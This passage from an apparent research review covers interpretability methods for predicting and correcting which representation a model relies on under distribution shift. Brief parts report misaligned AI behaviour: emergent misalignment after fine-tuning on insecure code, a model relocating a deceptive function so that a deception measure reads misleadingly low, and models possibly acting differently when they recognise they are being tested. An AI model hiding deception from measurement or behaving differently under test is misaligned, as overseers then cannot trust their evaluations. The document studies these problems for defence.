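Saliencro and colleagues report 53.1% accuracy on shifted inputs, compared with 50.3% for fixed top-4 routing with the same average number of experts. They also used the router's uncertainty and the experts' disagreement to detect shifted inputs. With this method, a random shifted input scored as more unusual than a random ordinary one 66.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a standard confidence score and 50% for chance. These results are weak evidence. One baseline scores exactly 0.4 points above another on all eight commonsense tasks with Llama, and other pairs show similarly constant gaps, which separate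 training runs would be very unlikely to produce. The researchers also describe the shifted inputs vaguely, saying little more than that they are harder or more ambiguous.

### Which outcome to expect, and whether it warns the user

A network is more likely to fall back on a default when a change removes the patterns its weights respond to, as blurring did with the faces. A specialist is more likely to respond confidently when the input contains a strong version of one of those patterns, even by accident, as with noise that resembles wrinkles or the painted bottle cap that activated the honeycomb unit. The type of change therefore matters as well as its size. Some heuristics appear only on unfamiliar inputs, so ordinary tests may not reveal which specialist will respond.

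In 2023, Kang and colleagues found similar trends in the drift towards a default in small image networks with and without two common kinds of activation rescaling. Rescaling can restore a signal that has shrunk, so one might expect it to prevent the drift.

Some defaults are easier for users to recognize than others. A classifier trained on ten equally common classes defaults to 10% for each, which is a clear warning if the user sees the probabilities, but not if the system shows only the top class. A network trained to predict age with squared error defaults to the average age in its training data, which looks like any other estimate. A plausible default like this can do more harm than an implausible answer, because users are less likely to question it.

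Developers can choose a training objective that makes a network cautious by default. In 2023, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that falls back to predicting average rewards will abstain. The trained network abstained more often as images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never did, even when its answers were likely to be wrong.

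An ill-fitting specialist gives no such warning, because its output can look just like a correct and confident answer. A common safeguard is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave-like function, asking for its values far from the training data. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of these questions from the training data alone. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same questions. Methods that measure uncertainty by distance from the training data rated those questions as the most uncertain, although the data already determined their answers.

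## Predicting which representation a model will use

A model's activations may reveal that it has started to rely on the wrong representation even when its output does not. If researchers could examine a model on familiar inputs and work out which representation it will use after a shift, they could find the failure before any user did. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls this hope a "test set for safety". The approach works only if the analysis still holds on inputs unlike those it was based on. As preliminary evidence that it might, the study found that features a sparse autoencoder had learned from text alone also responded to images.

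*Position* (2026) proposes a stricter test. An explanation should predict the model's behaviour on shifted inputs where the proposed mechanism still applies and competing shortcuts fail. For example, if a classifier uses the bird's shape, it should label gulls in forests correctly. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting such generalisation failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

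Two studies that tried to predict which representation a model will use seem to disagree about what to look for. Huang and colleagues found that the best predictors are the features that cause a model's answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a pattern inside a model can predict its behaviour even when disabling the pattern suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on it (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025).

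### Checking a model's intermediate steps

Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a given question is correct. In the price task, the prompt might ask whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $10. A program would check whether the price is above the lower bound, then whether it is below the upper bound, and answer "yes" only if both are true. Earlier interpretability research had found evidence that a language model solves the task this way. When a lira sign replaced the dollar sign, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, and Huang and colleagues wanted to identify the wrong answers.

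Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model carried out the usual checks on the new prompt:

1. Collect dollar prompts that the model answers correctly. Use them to find the directions that encode each check, by training the directions until interchange interventions along them change the answer as the program predicts. In Llama, the lower-bound check was in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.
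2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its coordinates along those directions.
3. Insert the coordinates for one check into the runs for several of the dollar prompts.
4. Use the program to work out what each of those runs should now answer. The score is the share of runs that give that answer.

Suppose the new prompt asks about an item that costs 7 lira, with bounds of 5 and 10, so the lower-bound check should pass. The researcher inserts this prompt's coordinate into runs on dollar prompts with prices that are too low, such as a $3 item with the same bounds. The model normally answers "no" to these, but should now answer "yes". If 9 out of 10 runs switch, the coordinate clearly encodes "pass" and the score is 0.9. If the lira sign disrupted the check, the coordinate might be ambiguous and only 4 runs might switch, which suggests that the model's answer about the lira item is unreliable.

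For a task without such a program, the researcher takes the expected answer from the model itself. If the model outputs that a city is in Peru, the researcher copies the coordinates that encode the country into runs about other cities and checks whether those runs also give "Peru". This assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same across many changes of context.

The second method, value probing, avoids these extra runs. The researcher trains a linear classifier on the coordinates from the familiar prompts to separate "pass" from "fail". For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the more likely value. If passes cluster around 3 and fails around −3, a new coordinate of 0.2 gives a probability near 50%, which is a warning. But like other normalised scores, this one can be high for unfamiliar inputs. A coordinate of 30 would give a probability close to 100%,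 although no familiar prompt produced a coordinate near 30.

### Results on ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, with two shifts each:

- **Price check:** the prompt used a lira sign, or contained typing errors and abbreviations.
- **Odd name out:** the model had to find the name that appeared only once in a sentence. The shifts used Chinese names or a reworded question.
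- **City and country:** the model had to name a city's country. The shifts changed the language of the prompt's field names or used worked examples from a single country.
- **Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU):** this test covers 57 subjects. The shifts replaced the labels A to D with "Alfa" to "Delta", or added a fifth option that claimed the answer was A.
- **Harry Potter:** the model had instructions not to discuss the books, and the prompt asked which book a passage came from. The shifts used longer passages or a reworded prompt.

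Half of the answers in each test set were right. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The baselines were the model's own confidence, calculated in four ways from its output probabilities, and probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without knowledge of the mechanism.

On familiar inputs, the baselines were often good. In the price task, a probe on the prompt's last token scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. With the lira sign, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The table shows one shift from each task:

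| Task and shift | Best of four confidence scores | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check, lira sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Odd name out, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City and country, field names in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

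Counterfactual simulation performed best on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over prior baselines. Value probing was less reliable, with scores from 0.611 to 0.870. Counterfactual simulation's results depended on how the team read the model's output. On the lira prompts, a version that compared the first few tokens of the answers scored only 0.624, no better than the baselines. A version that first extracted the "yes" or "no" scored 0.856, but this requires knowing the form of a correct answer.

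Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew with the size of the shift. When the worked examples in the country task used only cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the AUC was 0.933 for the best confidence score and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the best confidence score's AUC fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's was 0.931.

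The results on multiple-choice knowledge were weak. On familiar questions, the model's own confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. With new option labels, the best confidence score was 0.761, compared with 0.777 for value probing and 0.784 for the last-token probe. Questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so the mechanism the team used describes how the model picks an option, not how it works out which one is right. Checking that mechanism can detect a muddled choice but gives little evidence of whether the model knew the subject.

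A feature that causes a model's answer does not necessarily predict well whether that answer is correct. Some representations in early layers had strong effects under interchange interventions but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether its final answer is right or wrong.

The method uses familiar data to learn where to look, but it also has to run the model on each new input. Li and colleagues tried to forecast the model's behavior before the shift, which this method can't do.

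### Models that fit the same data with different rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after its partner. The training set contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", or neither, such as "(()". Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds.

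The team then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, such as "())(". A model that uses the counting rule labels all of these "true", and one that uses the nesting rule labels them "false". Li and colleagues scored the models by the nesting rule, so a model that always counts gets 0% and one that always checks nesting gets 100%.

The models formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and had accuracy near 0%. Another approximately followed the nesting rule, though only three of the 270 models followed it perfectly. The third cluster had about a dozen models, which gave almost identical answers. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. Their accuracy was about 55% because this heuristic matched the nesting rule only on test strings that began with a closing bracket.

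These models can't have relied on the first bracket alone in training. The heuristic gets every true string right but only half of the false ones, which would give 75% accuracy on the familiar data. Li and colleagues think it is a leftover circuit that was useful early in training, and that the models later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this explanation. One-layer models that ended up counting often went through a stage in which they judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket. And the heuristic survived only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network doesn't need.

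A simpler possible explanation is that the model answers "true" only if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule fits every training string, because a string that starts with a closing bracket is never properly nested. In the unfamiliar strings the counts are always equal, so only the first bracket affects the answer. The model would appear to have switched to a heuristic, although it was applying one rule throughout. The leftover circuit could still explain how the model came to include the first bracket in its rule.

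The number of layers strongly influenced which rule a model learned. Of the 90 one-layer models, 61 followed the counting rule perfectly, compared with none of the 90 two-layer models and 5 of the 90 three-layer ones. Even with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could shift accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 points.

### Attention that predicts a rule without supporting it

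Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the rule in how the models processed familiar strings. They examined each head's attention to each bracket from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. In "())(", the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the third position, so that position violates nesting. A head separates the violation from the other positions if it gives the violation the most weight, as with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, or the least. The team called a head hierarchical if it made this separation on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violating and non-violating positions.

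Two types of head accounted for nearly all the cases. Violation-detecting heads always favoured the violations. Sign-matching heads favoured violations only if the last bracket was in violation, and otherwise favoured the other positions. Among the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

Models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Training settings alone did not explain this, because within each combination of depth and weight decay that produced varied behaviour, the median accuracy of models without such heads was no higher than the lower quartile for models with them.

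To test whether the attention patterns implement the nesting rule, the team replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, but it changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings substantially. Accuracy on unfamiliar strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads support the rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Attention in the sign-matching models had therefore been hindering the nesting rule, even though its pattern predicted that rule.

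Flattening all the heads at once can't show which one was responsible. Disabling one head at a time gave the same trend, but with smaller effects. The results also depend on whether heads are classified by their behaviour before or after the shift. The finding that sign-matching heads hinder the rule comes from classifying them after it. When heads were classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce accuracy for both types. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 77% were still hierarchical on unfamiliar ones. The heads that predict the nesting rule before the shift are therefore not quite the same group as those that hinder it afterwards.

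The effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable after the shift. A researcher who ablated attention only on familiar strings would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

They found a similar separation between prediction and causal effect in 79 transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "The bird that can sing has flown", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Can the bird that sing has flown?", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces "Has the bird that can sing flown?". The training sentences fit both rules. Attention patterns that reflected sentence structure predicted that a model would use the main-clause rule, but ablating those patterns did not change the model's behaviour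 on unfamiliar sentences.

### Predicting an answer or predicting a rule

The two sets of findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues studied which of one model's answers are wrong, while Li and colleagues studied which rule each of many models follows. The presence of a hierarchical head doesn't reveal a model's individual mistakes, because the same head is present for every input.

Counterfactual simulation might also fail to reveal the wrong rule. Suppose a researcher looks for the directions that encode "properly nested" in a model that only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. The two properties always have the same value on familiar strings, so the search may return the directions for equal counts instead. Given "())(", the model would answer "true", the coordinate would clearly encode "true", and inserting its value into other runs would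 make them output "true". If the researcher took the expected answer from the model itself, this wrong answer would score highly. Counterfactual simulation can detect when a familiar mechanism has broken down, but not when the mechanism works as usual and was the wrong one all along.

The approach of Li and colleagues can help when a model uses the wrong rule, but it depends on knowing which internal patterns go with which rule. They could check that link on hundreds of models, whereas developers of a large language model usually have only one and would have to assume that a pattern goes with the rule it appears to go with. A correlation across models, like the straight line that relates a trained behaviour's rates on two topics, supports predictions without identifying a cause. A readable pattern can also have little influence on the output. For example, the authority directions decoded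 almost perfectly on facts where authority wording hardly changed the answers.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposed a competition that tests prediction on much harder material, olympiad-level mathematics. Participants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still be right after a specified kind of change to the problem. The organisers convert each problem into a program with adjustable inputs, such as the side lengths of a triangle, so they can generate new versions with known answers. A solution counts as fragile if the model gets most of the new versions wrong.

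The plan was for 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, with at least eight models. On a sample validation set for one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last input token predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied across repeated splits of the data, with a spread of 7.5 points for the probe and 10.1 for the classifier, so the probe's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Neither baseline used the causal methods of Huang and colleagues, which need an account of how the model solves each problem, and nobody has such an account for olympiad mathematics.

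### Interventions that create unnatural activations

Causal methods change a model's activations, and may create ones that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is common and can make the resulting explanations misleading.

Suppose a model's activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Swapping coordinates in enough pairs will produce such a point for almost any shape. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including the one that Huang and colleagues used to locate features, and found that each produced activations that differed from natural ones more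 than natural ones differed from each other. They add that this alone doesn't invalidate the conclusions of earlier studies.

Some of these differences are harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, changing the activation along it doesn't affect the output. If they respond only to whether a coordinate is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to an unnatural 7 doesn't either. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on what the researcher is claiming, because an edit that leaves the final output unchanged can still alter what an individual layer computes and could mislead a researcher studying that layer.

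In a harmful case, the edit activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, and three ReLU units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two typical activation vectors. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

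| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class to A, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network uses this direction to recognise A. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited vector to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum fell to 0 and the effect disappeared. That point is also the average of the two A vectors, so this network doesn't classify even the average of class A as A.

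An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a separate context input to the network. After the first edit, the network outputs C once the context input exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations the input must be at least 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only with small context inputs would miss this change, and it is impossible to test every context.

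The objection affects the two prediction studies differently. Counterfactual simulation inserts coordinates from unfamiliar runs into familiar ones, which can create unnatural combinations. Its AUCs are still valid because they are computed against whether the answers were actually right, but it is less certain that the located features are the ones the model ordinarily uses. Li and colleagues flattened every attention pattern at once, a state the models never encountered in training, so some of the change in accuracy may come from the intervention itself. Their prediction from attention patterns is unaffected because it involved no intervention.

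Grant and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a penalty that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the relevant features. On artificial data, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance between natural and edited activations from 0.043 to 0.024, and the share of interchange interventions that produced the expected answer fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and the team has no reliable way to tell them apart.

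### Whether reading activations helps in ordinary conversations

Huang et al. and Li et al. knew the task and the candidate algorithms in advance. For most language model behaviour, both are unknown. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behaviour in such cases.

CHIVE is a system in which one AI model investigates another. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator model then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original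 names had caused most of the errors.

Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The team counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

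- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features at each token, with a short description of each.

On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of the tools improved the predictions. The table gives the AUC for three different predictors:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
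|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the team changed the number of requests or tried to find better instructions for using the tools.

The predictor used the tools' output, but that output usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001. When the autoencoder's output changed a prediction, the change was usually towards predicting that the edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy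 fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

In one misleading case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it stopped the behaviour.

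Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, both on their own behaviour and on each other's. The models improved substantially and came close to Opus reading the same conversations. But each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same examples, so there was no sign that it was using its own internal state.

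The team let tools read activations but not change them, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. The test therefore doesn't cover counterfactual simulation or other interchange-based methods. It also concerns edits to a single prompt, while Huang and colleagues' method had its largest advantage over confidence scores when a shift had greatly reduced accuracy.

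*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the work, points out that anyone who can run the model could answer these questions by editing the prompt. Tools that read activations should be most valuable where no clean experiment is possible, such as when deciding whether a model refrained from harm because it recognised that it was being tested. A member of the team notes in the comments that it is hard to build a realistic test in which a model could kill someone. In such cases, nobody has a correct answer to check the tools against either. The team recommends treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive evidence.

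## Changing which representation a model uses

When researchers find that a model relies on the wrong representation, they can try to make it use another one. The training data fit both the right rule and the wrong one, so every method has to add some information. Last-layer retraining adds labelled examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Nobody can collect such examples for a shift that nobody expects, and other methods use different information:

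| Method | Effect on the choice | What developers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Gives existing features new weights | Labelled examples in which the shortcut fails |
| Feature trimming | Switches off features in a trained classifier | A judgement of which features are irrelevant |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Removes a concept while the model trains | The unwanted concept |
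| Gradient projection | Stops training from adding reliance on one direction | A shortcut that changes the weights more than the task does |
| Several candidate goals | Keeps more than one goal that fits the training data | Unlabelled inputs from the new setting |
| Instruction-controlled gates | Lets an instruction turn cues up or down | A list of the cues, and labels based on the shortcut |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | Keeps the model's default behaviour close to the original | A context in which the original model behaves well |
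| Later-layer fine-tuning | Limits training to the last few layers | Evidence that the behaviour spreads less from there |
| Training on reasons | Teaches principles along with actions | The principles |

### Trimming spurious features

To switch off an unwanted feature, a person first has to find it and recognise what it represents. Single activations are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

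x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation vector, each vᵢ is a fixed unit vector, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't capture. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. For example, let v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The vector (5.1, 4) then equals 2v₁ + 5v₂ plus an error of (0.1, 0). Setting f₁ to 0 switches off feature 1 and leaves (3.1, 4).

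Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier without any labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy on the training data would change if each feature were zero.
2. Look at the texts that activate each important feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
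3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still off.

The team tested SHIFT on professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 features that contributed to its accuracy. They judged 55 of these irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier's answers did not depend on gender.

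| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After trimming | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After trimming and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Selecting features by human judgement worked as well as selecting them with labels. When the team instead switched off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, accuracy was also 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

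Other researchers repeated the experiment and argued that the biographies are too easy a test. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding, the model's first step, which turns each token into a vector without using its context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. They then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the model's first layer, with no sparse autoencoder. This classifier reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on its worst group. The same approach reached 86.5% on the fourth layer, which the original experiment used.

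The shortcut in this test was largely a short list of words, so the result can't show whether SHIFT would work on a shortcut that can't be listed this way, such as giving answers that look good to people instead of answers that are good.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* extended the method to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and replaced the human judge with a language model. Removing the selected features again improved a biased classifier. The autoencoders reached about 85% of their final score in the first tenth of training, possibly because the test needs only crude features.

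SHIFT fails under an unforeseen shift if the judge can't recognise the feature that will mislead the model. Features for "true" and for "what experts believe" would be active on nearly the same familiar statements, and the judge might not be able to tell them apart from the texts that activate them. SHIFT also can't remove anything in the error term ε, which held 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations the team studied.

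### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, instead remove the unwanted concept while the model is learning. If a unit vector s represents the concept, the method replaces each activation vector h with

h' = h − (h · s)s

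For h = (2, 5) and s = (1, 0), h' is (0, 5). Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, so the weights that read the first coordinate of h' don't change. The model has to fit the training examples without the concept.

The team searched for the concept without using any inputs from the shifted data. They analysed activations on the training data and on the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, using either sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They then read the texts that activated each direction and chose which directions to remove.

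They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Insecure code:** the model learns to write code with security flaws. Ordinary fine-tuning on such code causes emergent misalignment.
- **Pronouns:** the model completes a sentence with the pronoun that fits the grammar. In training, a person's gender always goes with a particular profession, so the model can use the profession instead.
- **Two questions:** each prompt contains two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar. The model should answer one and ignore the other, but in training either question leads to the right answer.

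In models trained on insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. With principal component analysis, the reduction was 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B.

A method that made the model learn less would also reduce misalignment, so Casademunt and colleagues compared their models with models trained on fewer examples. Their models were much less misaligned for the same amount of insecure code. Removing the directions the researchers chose also worked better than removing random directions or the highest-ranked ones.

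In the other two tasks, the misleading cue was present in all the training data. On test data that reversed the cue, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoders worked better here than principal component analysis. The method failed on one pair of questions, one about subject-verb agreement and one about pronouns, because the team could not isolate features for such similar grammatical ideas.

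*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model for medical text. Blocking features related to data artefacts during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

Concept ablation prevents a model from using one concept but doesn't determine what it uses instead. The model can still use any part of the concept that the chosen directions miss, or a second shortcut that nobody noticed. Even a well-chosen direction can be the wrong target. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with bad medical advice, steering away from the persona direction during training roughly doubled the rate of misaligned answers.

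Continued training can also make the list of removed features outdated. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) describes an experiment that alternated between ablating features linked to deception and fine-tuning a model against the ablation. When the researchers kept blocking the features they had identified in the first round, the model's perplexity rose to as much as 120 after one round of fine-tuning. They concluded that the features had changed meaning. The model could also move the deceptive function back to features they had counted as removed, which made their measure of deception misleadingly low.

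### Blocking new reliance on a direction

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object to concept ablation on two grounds. First, developers often don't know the unwanted concept in advance. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised the researchers who discovered it. Second, the model may need the concept for legitimate work. A model with no representation of malice, for instance, might be worse at recognising malicious code.

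Their method, GRASP, looks for the shortcut in the weights:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way, with low-rank updates, and record how the weights changed at each place in the network.
2. For each of these weight matrices, find the pair of directions that accounts for the largest part of the change. One direction, v, describes the input that the change responds to, and the other, u, the output it produces.
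3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, but remove the component along that pair from every gradient matrix g:

g' = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

Suppose g has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and u and v are both (1, 0). Then uᵀgv = 3, and g' has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). The weight from the first input to the first output keeps its pretrained value while the others train. Concept ablation would instead remove the coordinate itself, along with whatever the pretrained model used it for.

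The method works if the largest change belongs to the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it often does, because a shortcut such as a malicious persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. They also argue that the shortcut's push is larger, because the pretrained model doesn't expect the shortcut to accompany the task. Under these assumptions, they proved a lower bound on how closely the estimated directions match the true ones:

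match ≥ 1 − 2 / (R√r)

A match of 1 is perfect, R is the size of the shortcut's average push relative to the task's, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. The formula omits a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If R = 10 and r = 25, the match is at least 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. If R = 1 and r = 4, the bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing.

In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. In a third test, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP more than halved that shift.

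The method can fail when the shortcut is subtle, because the task might then account for the largest change. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the algorithm still removes the direction of largest change, which could belong to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions before deciding whether to remove them, so the method still needs some human judgement.

### Keeping several hypotheses

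Removing a shortcut requires deciding that it is a shortcut. A model can postpone that decision by learning more than one rule that fits the training data. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, did this for the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of going to the coin:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right, and recorded which situations earned a reward.
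2. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and saving images from the first 50 time steps. It received no rewards.
3. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
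5. The agent trained for 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

In a version without the human choice, the agent maximised the average of the two candidates. This makes sense when an agent can often satisfy both, for example by picking up the coin on the way to the end. The team tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
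|---|---|
| Fixed routine that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 points better than a routine that ignores the coin, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent with the human choice did 16.20 points better than that routine, and it went back for a coin that the standard agent had passed. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The researchers did not report a score for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the wrong goal and how much from difficult levels.

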